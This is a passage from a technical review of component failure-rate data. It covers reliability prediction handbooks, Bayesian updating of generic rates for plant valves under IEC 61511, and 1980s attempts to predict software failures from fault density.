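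| Method | Ground, benign | Ground, fixed |
|---|---|---|
| British Telecom, fifth edition | 2.6 | 2.6 |
| Bellcore Issue 4 | 35 | 53 |
| Bellcore Issue 5 | 138 | 276 |
| MIL-HDBK-217E, Notice 1 | 111 | 166 |
| MIL-HDBK-217F, Notice 1 | 35 | 79 |
| MIL-HDBK-217F, Notice 2 | 27 | 119 |
| 217Plus, best commercial practice | 0.30 | 0.37 |
| 217Plus, typical practice | 4.9 | 6.0 |
| 217Plus, worst commercial practice | 20 | 24 |

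The process grades alone change the 217Plus result by a factor of about 65. If companies really differ that much, a method without such grades cannot be accurate. But a company that grades itself generously can improve its prediction far more than by relabelling its transistors from JAN to JANTX. Successive editions of the same handbook also disagree. Bellcore's Issue 5 gives about four times the failure rate of Issue 4 for the same card in the benign environment.

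Nicholls cites three comparisons of PRISM predictions with field data, all by outside companies. In 2002 TRW Automotive found a very strong correlation between predicted failure rates and six months of warranty data, but only after it had fed the warranty data into the prediction, so the result shows very little about how well PRISM predicts a new product. In 2003 Northrop Grumman compared predictions for three circuit cards in military aircraft with field data. The predictions were too optimistic until the analysts replaced PRISM's default stresses with more realistic ones.

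Raytheon's results from 2004 are the most favourable. For three military electronics units, with the default process grades, two predictions were within 3 per cent of the observed failure rate and the third was within 18 per cent. Luck probably contributed to this agreement, because even with a perfect prediction, a unit would need about 1,100 recorded failures before chance variation in the count fell to 3 per cent. Three units from one company are also a small sample.

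The current edition is 217Plus: 2015, Notice 1. According to its publisher, Quanterion, it covers all the major component categories in MIL-HDBK-217.

### FIDES

FIDES, the French method, goes furthest towards physics of failure. France's defence procurement agency commissioned it because French companies had been correcting MIL-HDBK-217 with their own factors, and this "tuning" was working less and less well (DGA, 2016). The agency also considered 217Plus unsuitable for complicated missions and rugged environments. Eight companies, including Airbus and Thales, developed FIDES between 2001 and 2004.

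The failure rate is the product of three terms: a physical rate, a factor for how the part's manufacturer works and a factor for the processes of the company that builds and supports the equipment. To calculate the physical rate, the analyst divides the equipment's life into phases. An aircraft computer might spend part of the day in flight, part on the ground with the power on and the rest parked. Each phase has its own temperature, temperature swings, humidity and vibration, and contributes to the total in proportion to its duration. Two units that would share a category in MIL-HDBK-217 can therefore have quite different rates.

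The process factor comes from an audit that uses a FIDES guide with questions about design, production, operation and maintenance. Like the process grades in 217Plus, the factor is meant to account for failures that do not start with a part. Kosinski and colleagues find FIDES hard to use early in a project because the analyst needs to know so much about the part and its manufacture.

The latest edition of the guide, 2022 Edition A, is available in English. *FIDES 2022 French Guide Release And now English* (tourtelier_d, 2023), a post by a member of the website's team, lists its changes, which include new categories of chip package and a time base that no longer assumes a one-year mission profile. The team's free software still used the 2009 edition when the same writer later answered a user's question. According to ESCCON's *Update on the FIDES method in the frame* (2019), the International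 Electrotechnical Commission, which publishes IEC 61508, accepted a proposal in 2017 to turn the method into an international standard.

Kosinski and colleagues write only that FIDES "claims to be designed" for commercial parts, and they tested none of the handbooks themselves. The main argument for FIDES's accuracy is therefore that its inputs are more detailed.

### Bans that did not end the handbook's use

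In 1994, US Secretary of Defense William Perry told the armed forces to prefer commercial standards to military ones. A review of military standards that began that year identified MIL-HDBK-217 as the only one that needed priority action. After Notice 2, the US Department of Defense stopped updating the handbook and looked to industry for something better (Bechtold, 2008, *Revamping MIL-HDBK-217*).

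The US Army went further and cancelled the handbook's use in its specifications. General Motors adopted the Army's policy of February 1996 and extended it to "a similar component reliability assessment method such as SAE PREL", which the car industry had developed. The Army's regulation *Army Acquisition Policy* (2011) barred both the handbook and its derivatives from requests for bids. The Army has since replaced that regulation, most recently with *Army Operation of the Adaptive Acquisition Framework* (2023), so relying on the ban requires checking the current text.

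Meanwhile another part of the Department, its standardization office, had decided to revive the handbook. In December 2007 it told the Crane division of the US Navy's Naval Surface Warfare Center to prepare revision G. Crane hoped to finish by the end of 2009, but in 2024 Kosinski and colleagues still gave February 1995 as the date of the last update. Peter and colleagues opposed the revision. They want the Department to cancel the handbook and require physics-of-failure models, validated by the manufacturer, for every major subsystem and critical component.

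Two surveys by Crane, one of people and one of products, give different impressions of how widely engineers still used the handbook. In the 2008 survey of people, 80 per cent of respondents said they used it. Bechtold describes the survey of products, which covered 1,900 commercial electronic items. Only 437 had a published prediction with a traceable source, so for most products a buyer could not find out where the failure rate came from. MIL-HDBK-217 was the source for 167 items, which is 38 per cent of those with traceable predictions but only 9 per cent of the total.

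People kept using the handbook partly because it is free, needs little information and is familiar to nearly every reliability engineer. According to the analysis of the US Army's survey, it also serves as a "one size fits all" tool, and contracts often failed to rule it out. Kosinski and colleagues describe how contracts encourage its use despite the official warnings. A customer asks for a single probability that a satellite will survive its design life, and contractors commonly show that they meet it by adding up rates from MIL-HDBK-217, even though the industry knows many of those rates are wrong.

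Customers also want predictions they can compare. Many companies had invented private correction factors for the old models, so their figures were no longer comparable. Bechtold, a Boeing engineer, chaired a group called VITA 51 that agreed on a common set of corrections. By her account, the corrections did not need a rigorous derivation "so long as the resulting numbers made sense and could be standardized." The group cut the quality factor for commercial chips from 10 to 1, which lowers their predicted failure rate tenfold. The participating companies had seen commercial chips improve, so the direction of the change is reasonable, but companies can agree on a number that is wrong for all of them.

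### What engineers now use first

Kosinski and colleagues, including engineers from Raytheon and Lockheed Martin, rank handbooks third among sources of failure data. They prefer records from satellites in orbit, because these come from real equipment in real use, followed by data from life tests on the ground. However, the orbital records often contain few or no failures, and operators may keep the details secret.

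Even a measured failure rate can depend heavily on assumptions. In the usual life test for a chip, a manufacturer runs several hundred chips at 125°C for 1,000 hours, and often none fails. The manufacturer then assumes an activation energy, typically 0.7 electronvolts, uses it to convert the test hours to hours of normal use at 55°C, and calculates a 60 per cent upper confidence limit on the failure rate. With 300 chips, the 300,000 test hours count as about 23 million hours of normal use. If no chip fails, the upper limit is 0.039 failures per million hours, or 39 FIT. With an assumed activation energy of 0.5 electronvolts, the same test would give 136 FIT.

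The test also misses some causes of failure, because heat does not speed up every mechanism. Many published results cover only the silicon, not the package. Some suppliers report only the last few years of data, which hides earlier failures. Others may have calculated their figures with MIL-HDBK-217.

Where neither kind of data exists, the engineer chooses a handbook according to the part. Kosinski and colleagues still consider MIL-HDBK-217 good for resistors and capacitors built to military specifications. For commercial parts, they suggest SR-332 or the VITA corrections. They call the old models for crystals, transformers, coils and fuses antiquated and incorrect. For integrated circuits, they urge engineers to use operating or test data when available.

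## Adjusting generic data to a particular plant or product

Tailoring a generic failure rate means adjusting it to fit a particular plant better. Engineers usually choose a source first, then match its definitions to the equipment, correct for operating conditions, and widen the uncertainty to allow for those corrections. Once the plant is running, they update the rate with the plant's own failure data and continue to monitor it.

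### Choosing the source

HSE's *Offshore accident and failure frequency data sources*, published in 2017, is a guide to judging failure data for oil and gas installations in British waters. Ideally the data would come from the installation itself, but rare failures happen too seldom on one installation to provide enough. The next sources, in the guide's order of preference, are similar installations nearby, the UK continental shelf, the whole North Sea, the Gulf of Mexico where relevant, and finally the world. If no offshore data exist, data from onshore plants or ships may do.

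The researchers also ask how many failures a rate is based on and how accurately the exposure is known. They consider exposure the largest source of uncertainty in failure frequencies. In their review of data on British offshore pipelines, for example, operators reported ten releases from control umbilicals in operation between 2001 and 2012, but the total exposure is known only to lie between 13,781 and 26,830 kilometre-years. The release rate is therefore uncertain by nearly a factor of two, even before allowing for chance variation in the number of releases.

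Old data are another problem. HSE's researchers looked at ten offshore safety cases from 2008 to 2012 and found that some cited data sources more than ten years old. Operators regularly updated their risk assessments for changes such as the number of people on board, but typically did not update the failure data. Newer data can also be hard to get. The researchers could not get the latest reports from SINTEF's database of well blowouts because only the project's sponsors have access.

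Outside the offshore industry, engineers have fewer sources to choose from. *Avoiding Engineering Catastrophe* (Clay, Kidd and colleagues, 2019) quotes a reliability textbook as saying that data collection peaked in the 1980s and that most published sources have not been updated since the 1990s. It also cites a 2009 HSE study of layers of protection analysis, a method that estimates how often an accident will get past all of a plant's safeguards. Many of the analyses in that study used inappropriate generic data.

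The way a source groups its failures can change which workers appear to be most at risk. Risktec's *Essence of the accuracy and acceptability of failure rate data* (2018) compares two sets of leak sizes, apparently hole diameters in millimetres. The highest individual risk fell on office staff, who work away from the process, when the sizes were 10, 25 and 50, but on process workers when they were 3, 10, 30 and 100.

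### Matching the equipment and the failure mode

Once engineers have a source, they have to decide how narrow a category to use. HSE's researchers illustrate this with valve data from OREDA's 2009 handbook. The rates are per million hours and count every kind of failure. ESD stands for emergency shutdown.

| Valves | Million hours | Failures | Lower | Mean | Upper |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All types | 22.29 | 289 | 1.30 | 13.57 | 37.01 |
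| Non-return | 1.85 | 0 | 0.001 | 0.27 | 1.02 |
| All ESD | 3.71 | 98 | 3.82 | 25.08 | 61.92 |
| ESD, ball | 2.35 | 61 | 3.95 | 26.82 | 66.73 |
| ESD, butterfly | 0.24 | 2 | 1.46 | 8.25 | 25.96 |
| ESD, gate | 1.07 | 33 | 3.98 | 26.40 | 65.31 |
| ESD, plug | 0.04 | 2 | 8.78 | 49.49 | 155.76 |

The rate for all valves would be wrong for a shutdown valve, because it includes non-return valves, which hardly ever fail. The researchers recommend the rate for all emergency shutdown (ESD) valves rather than separate rates for the four designs, because the intervals for those rates overlap.

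The two designs may have different failure rates even though their intervals overlap. The mean for plug valves is six times that for butterfly valves, but two failures of each design are too few to show whether the difference is real. If the true rates were the same, plug valves would still do at least this badly about one time in ten. An engineer who has a good physical reason to expect plug valves to stick should keep the two designs separate, and the researchers agree that judgement can overrule the statistics here.

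A safety case needs the λ for dangerous undetected failures alone, so the engineer has to go back to the data sheet for it. The 25.08 also includes other failures, and using it in the PFD formula with a yearly test gives 0.11, which is too high even for SIL 1. Some sources don't have the data to work out the dangerous undetected rate. Britain's database of offshore hydrocarbon releases covers more than 4,500 incidents and notes whether operators used shutdown systems, but it doesn't contain enough information to calculate how often those systems fail on demand.

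A published failure probability per demand may not suit a plant that uses the component more or less often than the plants that supplied the data. *Industry-Average Performance for Components and Initiating Events* (Ma, Wierman and Kvarfordt, 2021) gives averages for US nuclear plants. Air-operated valves failed to open 50 times in 165,942 demands, or about 0.0003 per demand. The 1,755 valves had roughly six demands a year each over the 15 years of data, so a valve that seized usually stayed undiscovered for no more than about two months. If valves seize at a constant rate regardless of use, that rate is about 0.22 per million hours. A valve of the same kind that moves only in a yearly test would then have a probability of failure on demand (PFD) of about 0.001, three times the published figure. But if movement causes the failures, the published probability applies unchanged.

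Tests may also differ from real demands. For relief valves, Ma and colleagues used only data from actual demands, because these reflect performance in service better than tests do. They also give separate probabilities for events such as a pump having to restart partway through an emergency, since ordinary test data may not apply to such events.

### Correcting for conditions

In the three-site valve example, a valve tested yearly has a PFD of 0.0073 (SIL 2) at the generic mean of 1.66 failures per million hours, and 0.0175 (SIL 1) at site B's rate of 4.0. If the new plant handles the same corrosive fluid as site B, the engineer should use data from corrosive service rather than the mean of all three sites.

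Often the source has no separate data for the plant's conditions, so the engineer uses a multiplier, like the pi factors in MIL-HDBK-217. A multiplier is only valid with the base rate it was meant for. Site B's rate is eight times the 0.5 per million hours at the other two sites, so a table might list a factor of 8 for corrosive fluid. That factor applies to the rate of 0.5 at the clean sites. Multiplying the generic mean by 8 gives 13.3 per million hours, more than three times the true rate at site B, because the mean already includes the corrosive site. OREDA's averages come from mixed conditions, so it is hard to know what base rate a multiplier from another source should be applied to.

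The multipliers themselves may be poorly supported. Clay and colleagues found it difficult to judge the evidence for published "stress factors". In one set, the factor for railway equipment is twice that for equipment on a ship in exposed waters, which is surprising.

Experts can correct the published rate instead, but HSE's researchers warn that this adds uncertainty. An expert who starts from the published rate may also stay too close to it, a bias that Bedford and colleagues list as anchoring.

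Any correction should therefore widen the range around the rate. If the generic rate could be wrong by a factor of 3 in either direction and the multiplier by a factor of 2, the corrected rate could be wrong by a factor of about 3.7, assuming the two errors are independent and roughly lognormal. With a gamma distribution, the engineer can widen the range by dividing both α and β by the same number, which leaves the mean unchanged and multiplies the variance by that number.

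### Updating the rate with the plant's own failures

The gamma distribution that OREDA's method fitted to the three sites, with α = 0.77 and β = 0.465 million hours, can serve as a prior. This is a probability distribution for the new plant's failure rate before the plant has any data. The prior gives each possible rate λ a density proportional to

λ^(α−1) × e^(−βλ).

The plant then runs for T million hours and has n failures. For a given λ, the number of failures follows a Poisson distribution, so the probability of exactly n failures is

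(λT)^n × e^(−λT) / n!

Bayes' theorem says to multiply the two. Leaving out the factors that don't contain λ, the product is

λ^(α+n−1) × e^(−(β+T)λ).

This has the same form as the prior, with α + n in place of α and β + T in place of β. The updated distribution, called the posterior, is therefore also a gamma distribution, and its mean is (α + n)/(β + T). The same mean can be written as a weighted average of the generic rate and the plant's own rate:

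mean = [β/(β+T)] × (α/β) + [T/(β+T)] × (n/T)

The weight on the generic rate falls as the plant's operating hours grow.

Suppose the new plant runs 50 valves for ten years, or 4.38 million valve-hours, and records two failures. The posterior has α = 2.77 and β = 4.85, so its mean is 0.57 per million hours, down from 1.66. The 90 per cent interval narrows from 0.04–5.45 to about 0.15–1.23. The generic data have a weight of only about 10 per cent in the new estimate.

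An engineer who treated the valves at all three sites as one population would use the 55 failures in 40 million hours directly, with α = 55 and β = 40. The same two failures at the new plant would then lower the estimate only from 1.38 to 1.28, because the pooled prior has a weight of 90 per cent. Both engineers have the same records, but the prior has this much weight because the second engineer assumes that an hour at another site is as informative about this plant as an hour at the plant itself.

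With the first prior, the estimate can fall quickly, from 1.66 to 0.85 if the 50 valves pass their tests after one year without a failure. That reduction is reasonable if the crew tested every valve properly, but only partly justified if they skipped half of them.

The same failures must not be counted twice. If a company has contributed its records to OREDA, a prior based on OREDA already includes them, and the company should use only other records to update it. Double counting matters much more in a pool of three sites than in a pool of a hundred, where the effect is small.

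### How the US nuclear industry sets its priors

Nuclear plants in the United States have made this kind of update routine. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) maintains a risk model of every plant and uses the models daily, for example to judge how serious an incident was. Eide, Wierman and colleagues (2007) produced the first set of industry averages for these models, NUREG/CR-6928, typically with data from 1998 to 2002. Ma and colleagues' report is the third update of that set. Idaho National Laboratory still called it the most recent update in a later study with data through 2022. The methods come from the NRC's parameter estimation handbook, NUREG/CR-6823.

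Where the data allow, Ma and colleagues use empirical Bayes to estimate how failure rates vary between plants. They describe the variation with a gamma distribution, or with a beta distribution for probabilities per demand. OREDA's method is similar, but Ma and colleagues add the Kass-Steffey correction, which widens the distribution to account for uncertainty in the estimated mean and spread. A full two-stage Bayesian analysis starts with a prior for the distribution's parameters, α and β, and updates it with the other plants' records. It then averages over all the plausible values of α and β when it updates the rate for the plant in question.

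When there is no useful estimate of the variation between plants, the analyst can use the Jeffreys prior, which for a failure rate has α = 0.5 and β = 0. This adds half a failure and no operating time to the plant's own data. OREDA's entry for non-return valves, which had no failures in 1.85 million hours, is consistent with this rule, as 0.5/1.85 gives 0.27 failures per million hours.

The constrained noninformative prior is a compromise that takes its mean from generic data but is otherwise as vague as possible. For a failure rate, α is 0.5 and β is 0.5 divided by the generic mean. The table below shows how the choice of prior affects the estimate for the new plant's 50 valves after ten years. The last column assumes that the crew found 18 failures instead of 2.

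| Prior | α | β (million hours) | Mean before | After 2 failures | After 18 failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Variation between sites | 0.77 | 0.465 | 1.66 | 0.57 | 3.87 |
| Constrained noninformative | 0.5 | 0.301 | 1.66 | 0.53 | 3.95 |
| Jeffreys | 0.5 | 0 | none | 0.57 | 4.22 |
| All sites pooled | 55 | 40 | 1.38 | 1.28 | 1.64 |

After ten years with 50 valves, the choice among the first three priors hardly matters. The Jeffreys prior uses no generic data, yet after two failures it gives the same 0.57 as the prior based on the three sites. Generic data are most useful in the first few years, or for a plant with few valves.

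The original NUREG/CR-6928 used a simplified version of the constrained noninformative prior. Its distributions were deliberately very wide so that a plant's own data could easily move the estimate. Ma and colleagues explain that the updates dropped this prior because the wide distributions made the NRC's estimates of reactor core damage too uncertain. The updates instead use a Jeffreys prior updated with the whole industry's failures.

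The change makes the published distributions worse as priors for a single plant. For the air-operated valves, α is now 50.5 and β is about 166,000 demands. If a plant has 3 failures in 1,000 demands, ten times the industry average, updating the published distribution raises its mean only from 0.00030 to 0.00032 per demand. A constrained noninformative prior with the same initial mean would give about 0.0013.

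The analysts use the industry-wide distribution, which assumes no differences between plants, in two situations. The first is when empirical Bayes returns no result. This can happen because the plants differ no more than chance would explain, and a narrow distribution is then justified. The second is when empirical Bayes returns an extremely wide distribution, with the 5th percentile more than four orders of magnitude below the mean. In the original study, the analysts kept the distribution wide in such cases by setting α to at least 0.3. They now use the narrow industry-wide distribution instead, even though very large differences between plants may be the reason the empirical Bayes distribution was so wide. The analysts did not find such wide distributions credible, and when there are few failures they may be right. But an engineer who borrows one of these narrow distributions should find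 out which situation it came from.

The latest update also changed the period, covering only 2006 to 2020. Earlier updates typically started in 1998 and covered a longer period each time. Idaho National Laboratory's *Industry Average Parameter Estimates* says the change responded to comments from the industry and that performance had continued to improve. Recent data are better if performance has really improved. But the industry benefits from lower rates, so it is good that the report also lists the failures and demands, which let anyone check the rates.

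### When the plant's record contradicts the prior

The last column of the table shows the danger of an overconfident prior. A plant with 18 failures in 4.38 million hours has an observed rate of 4.1 per million hours. The pooled prior gives an updated rate of only 1.64, with a 90 per cent interval from 1.34 to 1.97. The observed rate is more than twice the upper limit of that interval. The updated rate gives the valve a PFD of 0.0072, which is SIL 2. With the prior that allows for differences between sites, the updated rate is 3.87 and the PFD is 0.017, which is SIL 1.

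The update formula averages the prior and the plant's data even when they disagree, and the result does not show the disagreement. The relative uncertainty still narrows, because the total number of failures has grown. According to O'Reilly's *Appendix B Generic Failure Data*, Ma and colleagues therefore caution analysts to check that the prior and the plant's data are consistent before combining them.

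Engineers usually check a prior by calculating how probable the plant's record would be if the prior were right, averaging the Poisson probability over all the rates in the prior. With the pooled prior, the probability of 18 or more failures is about one in 6,000. With the prior that allows for differences between sites, it is about one in ten, so this prior does not conflict with the data.

A low probability does not always mean that the prior is wrong. For the nuclear plant with 3 failures in 1,000 demands, the probability of a result at least that bad is about one in 270. But if a hundred identical plants ran the same check, there would be about a one-in-three chance that at least one got such a result by luck.

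If a plant's failure record disagrees with the generic data, the engineer should check that both cover the same kinds of failure before changing the prior. The plant's crew may have counted valves that closed slowly, while the generic data include only those that did not close. If the counts are comparable, the plant probably doesn't belong to the reference class. The engineer can then look for a better class, widen the prior or rely on the plant's own record.

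The same check applies to a record that looks too good. Under the pooled prior, the plant with two failures would be expected to have had about six, and the chance of two or fewer is around 7 per cent. The valves may be better than average, or the tests may be missing faults. A plant that uses the generic data only when its own record is worse will, on average, claim too low a failure rate.

### Monitoring after start-up

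In Norwegian offshore practice, the update has become a maintenance rule. SINTEF, the institute that prepared the 2015 OREDA handbook, also publishes the PDS data handbook, named after a Norwegian abbreviation for the reliability of computer-based safety systems. It gives rates of dangerous undetected failures for detectors, logic solvers, valves and other safety equipment, so engineers don't have to extract them from a list of failure modes. SINTEF bases the rates on field records, including OREDA's, and expert judgement.

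In guidelines that SINTEF published in 2008, Hauge and Lundteigen explain how to update such a rate during operation. The engineer needs the rate assumed in the design and a more conservative value, and treats the difference between them as the standard deviation of the prior. For a gamma distribution this gives

β = λ / (λ_c − λ)² and α = βλ,

where λ is the design rate and λ_c the conservative one. If the conservative value is twice the design rate, α is 1 and β is 1/λ. The prior is then worth one failure in the time in which the design rate predicts one. With a design rate of 1.66 and two failures in 4.38 million hours, the updated rate is 0.60, close to the 0.57 from the three-site prior.

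Under the guidelines, the plant's operator may then consider doubling the test interval if the new estimate is less than half the design rate and its whole 90 per cent interval lies below the design rate. The operator should halve the test interval if the estimate is more than twice the design rate and its whole 90 per cent interval lies above the design rate.

The plant with two failures meets the criterion for doubling its test interval, so it could test every two years instead of every year. The valve's PFD would then be about 0.005, still within SIL 2. The plant with 18 failures would have to test every six months. At a rate of 3.87 per million hours, this lowers the valve's PFD from 0.017 to 0.0085, which is back within SIL 2. The plant would still have to find out why its valves seize, because testing them more often does not make them seize less often.

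Requiring the whole uncertainty interval to lie on one side of the design rate keeps plants from reacting to chance variation. With 50 valves and a design rate of 1.66, a single year without failures would not justify doubling the test interval, even though the estimate based on the three-site prior would already be about half the design rate.

### What the IEC standards require

The 2016 edition of IEC 61511, the standard for the process industries, requires the engineer to document and justify the failure data used in a PFD calculation. The data must be credible, traceable and based on field experience with similar devices in a similar operating environment. The engineer must also assess the uncertainty of the data and allow for it in the calculation. After start-up, the operator must check whether the actual failure and demand rates match those assumed in the design.

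These conditions would be hard to meet with MIL-HDBK-217, because it gives neither an interval nor a failure count. An OREDA data sheet gives both, but the engineer still has to argue that the sites are similar enough.

IEC 61511 and IEC 61508 both use confidence levels to deal with uncertainty. IEC 61511 calls for data at an upper confidence limit of at least 70 per cent. When engineers rely on field data to decide how much redundancy the hardware needs, IEC 61508 requires them to improve the system until they are more than 90 per cent confident that it meets its target. For ordinary component data under IEC 61508, engineers should preferably use records from the site but may use generic sources.

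What these percentages achieve depends on how the engineer calculates them. For the three-site valves with a yearly test, the possibilities are:

| Calculation | Rate per million hours | Valve PFD | Band |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pooled data, 70 per cent limit | 1.49 | 0.0065 | SIL 2 |
| Mean of the distribution between sites | 1.66 | 0.0073 | SIL 2 |
| Distribution between sites, 70 per cent limit | 1.95 | 0.0085 | SIL 2 |
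| Distribution between sites, 90 per cent limit | 4.06 | 0.018 | SIL 1 |

The 70 per cent limit from the pooled data is lower than the plain mean of the distribution between sites. An engineer could therefore satisfy the wording of the requirement and still get a less cautious number than one who ignored confidence levels but accounted for the differences between sites. The 90 per cent limit from the distribution between sites is close to the rate at the worst of the three sites. At that level, a new plant with no data of its own could not claim SIL 2 for this valve unless it tested more often than once a year, but after ten years with two failures it could easily make the claim with annual testing.

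### Choosing the most favourable number

These rules let the engineer choose between sources, and people who need to reach SIL 2 have a reason to choose a source that gives that result. Bedford and colleagues use the term "motivational bias" for cases where an expert has an interest in a particular value. They also note that a manufacturer and its client may use the same data to argue opposite sides of a decision.

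Choosing the lowest of several published failure rates can distort a safety case even if nobody falsifies anything. Suppose an engineer finds five sources for a valve's failure rate. Each has a nine-in-ten chance of being within a factor of 3 of the plant's true rate, and is as likely to be too high as too low. If their errors are independent, the lowest of the five will typically be a little under half the true rate. An engineer who always uses the lowest will therefore claim a probability of failure on demand about half the real one. A reviewer who sees only the chosen source can't detect this.

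A manufacturer's certificate often gives the most favourable failure rate. That rate usually comes from a failure modes, effects and diagnostic analysis, in which an analyst lists the device's parts, gives each a failure rate and works out which failures would be dangerous and undetected. The rates for the parts often come from a handbook, so the certificate may share the handbook's weaknesses. The analysis also tends to cover the device as it leaves the factory. For a valve, it may leave out jamming by solids, corrosion from the process fluid and installation mistakes, all of which OREDA's field data include.

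Some manufacturers instead calculate failure rates from returned products. If a manufacturer has 10,000 valves in continuous service for a year and customers send back 20 that failed to close, the calculated rate is 0.23 failures per million hours. If customers return only one failed valve in five and repair or scrap the rest, the true rate is 1.14. The manufacturer may have no way of knowing what fraction of failed valves customers return.

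A certificate may still show that a new design has removed a failure common in older valves, an improvement that OREDA's records could not yet reflect. The engineer can then lower the generic rate by the share of past failures that the change would have prevented. That share is easier to check than a new rate for the whole valve.

HSE's researchers recommend two precautions to limit selective choice of data. First, engineers should use the same level of detail in OREDA throughout an assessment, whether the narrower category has a higher or lower rate than the broader one. Second, if a narrow category has too few data, they should repeat the calculation with the mean and upper limit from both that category and the one above it. They should then use the rate that gives a "cautious best estimate", and investigate further if the highest rate makes the risk intolerable.

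The researchers also want publishers to state the number of failures and the exposure behind every rate, which few did. A reviewer with both numbers for each candidate source can combine the data, see which source differs from the others and ask why the safety case relies on it.

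## Attempts to predict software failures from past projects

*Methodology for Software Reliability Prediction* (McCall, Randall and colleagues, 1987) reports that engineers predicting the reliability of US military computer systems used to calculate a figure for the hardware and assume that the software never failed. By the 1980s, hardware had improved so much that software was becoming the main influence on whether a system worked. McCall and colleagues wrote for the Rome Air Development Center, the US Air Force laboratory that had also taken charge of MIL-HDBK-217, and tried to produce a comparable handbook for software.

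### No parts and no wear

A software handbook cannot simply list parts with their failure rates. A diode of a given type goes into many products, and a laboratory can test it separately. The closest equivalent in a program is a single statement, but McCall and colleagues point out that nobody can meaningfully test a statement in isolation, and that many failures come from how statements interact.

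Software failures are also all systematic. Every copy of a program contains the programmer's mistakes, and no copy wears out. If 1,000 plants install the same logic solver and its program mishandles a certain input, each one will fail when it receives that input. A second logic solver with the same program gives no protection against this fault, because both will fail together if they receive the same inputs. In that case β, the fraction of shared failures in the earlier calculation for two valves, is 100 per cent.

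Fixing a software fault creates a further problem for anyone who collects failure data. A valve with a new seal is still the same type of valve, but a program with a changed line is a new item that, strictly speaking, starts with no operating hours. The change may have removed the only fault that mattered or added a worse one.

### The dispute over whether software has a failure rate

Some engineers conclude that a failure rate for software makes no sense, because a program does the same thing every time it has the same input and internal state. On this view, the program either contains a fault or does not, and chance plays no part. The aviation software standard DO-178C is close to this view. It sorts software into levels by how much care the developers must take, but states that meeting a level does not imply any failure rate.

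The usual reply is that the program may be deterministic but its inputs are not. Nobody knows in advance which inputs will arrive or when. The distribution of inputs and conditions that a system meets in use is called its operational profile. If p(x) is the probability that a demand brings input x, then

PFD = Σ p(x), summed over every x on which the program fails.

The sum depends on which inputs the faults affect and how probable the users make those inputs. Suppose the storage tank's logic solver runs a self-test for one minute at six every morning, and a fault makes it ignore a high level during that minute. If high levels occur at random times of day, the fault contributes 1/1,440, or 0.0007, to the PFD. At a plant where the crew starts filling tanks at the six o'clock shift change, one high level in twenty might fall within that minute, and the same fault would contribute 0.05. The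 program is the same in both cases, but the first figure would be within SIL 3 and the second within SIL 1.

This reply seems right, and it answers the objection that software has no failure rate. But the rate depends on both the program and how it is used. McCall and colleagues point out that a faulty program will not fail, even on a very fast computer, if it keeps processing data it has already handled correctly. They also cite work at Stanford University in which the extra risk of failure from a heavier workload varied over two orders of magnitude. This is a problem for military software, because the workload is likely to be heaviest in a conflict, when a failure does the most harm.

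The number of faults in a program is a poor guide to its failure rate, because some faults cause failures far more often than others. Wagner and Fischer (2006), in *A Software Reliability Model Based on a Geometric Sequence of Failure Rates*, rank a program's faults by how likely each is to cause a failure in use:

pₙ = p₁ × d^(n−1)

Here pₙ is the failure rate of the nth fault. In past projects at Siemens, d was between 0.92 and 0.96. When d is 0.94, the ten worst faults account for 46 per cent of the program's total failure rate and the worst 50 for 95 per cent, even if hundreds more remain. Two programs with the same number of faults can therefore fail at very different rates, depending on whether the developers have found the worst ones.

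### The Rome laboratory's formula

McCall and colleagues nevertheless started from fault density, the number of faults per line of code. They chose it because most historical records included the number of problems and the size of the program, but not the hours of operation. Their formula is

fault density = A × D × S

where A is a baseline for the type of application, D is a factor for the development environment and S is a factor for the software itself. They compare D and S to the pi factors in MIL-HDBK-217.

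The baselines come from 59 systems with more than five million lines of code in total. Weighted by program size, the averages are:

| Type of application | Systems | Faults per 1,000 lines |
|---|---|---|
| Airborne | 8 | 9 |
| Strategic (such as command and control) | 25 | 9 |
| Tactical | 5 | 2.7 |
| Process control | 2 | 1.7 |
| Production (such as business data processing) | 14 | 3.6 |
| Developmental (such as simulators) | 5 | 11 |

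For the storage tank's logic solver, an engineer would start from the process control baseline of 0.0017 faults per line. D is 0.76 if the developers belong to the organisation responsible for the whole application, 1.0 if they are outsiders who know the field, and 1.3 if they are software specialists with no direct connection to it. S is the product of several factors. The language factor is 1.4 for assembly and 1.0 for higher-level languages. The complexity factor is 1.5 for modules with many branches, 1.0 for moderately complex modules and 0.8 for simple ones. The review factor is 0.75 if reviewers find serious problems in fewer than a quarter of the modules.

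Suppose the logic solver's manufacturer wrote the program itself in a higher-level language, half the modules are simple and half moderately complex, and the review went well. Then

0.0017 × 0.76 × 1.0 × 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.00087 faults per line,

or about nine faults in a program of 10,000 lines.

The engineer multiplies this by a conversion ratio to get a failure rate. Across all the systems, McCall and colleagues found an average of 0.1 failures per computer hour and 0.0094 faults per line, a ratio of 10.6. The logic solver's program would then fail 0.0092 times an hour, or about once every 108 hours. The ratio varies from 1.2 to 23 between types of application, so the prediction could range from once every 950 hours to once every 50.

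Even the lowest of these rates is about 1,000 failures per million hours, whereas the λ assumed earlier for the logic solver was 0.1. The software figure counts every reported problem, but only about 6 per cent of problems were highly critical in the five systems for which McCall and colleagues had data on severity. Even at that proportion, the software would fail hundreds of times as often as the hardware. No safety engineer could use such a number, and it probably reflects military computing before 1987 more than a modern logic solver.

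### What the 59 projects showed

Fault densities varied very widely around the averages, from 0.1 to 54 per 1,000 lines among the strategic systems and from 1.8 to 27 among the airborne ones. The laboratory's project engineer wrote in the foreword that the worst Air Force programs were 390 times more error-prone than the best. An engineer who knows only that a program is "strategic" can therefore infer little about its fault density.

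The process control baseline has a different weakness, because neither of its two systems appears to have controlled a process. One displayed information for emergencies at a nuclear plant, and the other processed images.

Strategic systems had two and a half times the fault density of production systems, although McCall and colleagues had expected critical systems to have fewer faults per line. In operation, however, strategic systems failed about 0.011 times an hour, compared with 0.2 for production systems. McCall and colleagues explain that critical systems go through more formal testing, which removes most of the faults before anyone uses the system. Fault density counts the faults people found, including many they then fixed, so more thorough testing raises the measured fault density even as it improves the program.

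The same problem affects the factor for the development environment. Engineers can refine it with a checklist of 38 good practices, such as independent testing and formal reviews. For specialist developers with no direct connection to the application, the refined factor is (0.109 × share of practices used − 0.04)/0.014, and a separate rule keeps it between 0.5 and 2. A project that uses half the practices gets a factor of 1.04. One that uses 70 per cent gets the maximum of 2, so using more good practices nearly doubles the predicted fault density. The formula is based on eight projects, and McCall and colleagues acknowledge that the correlation is not statistically significant.

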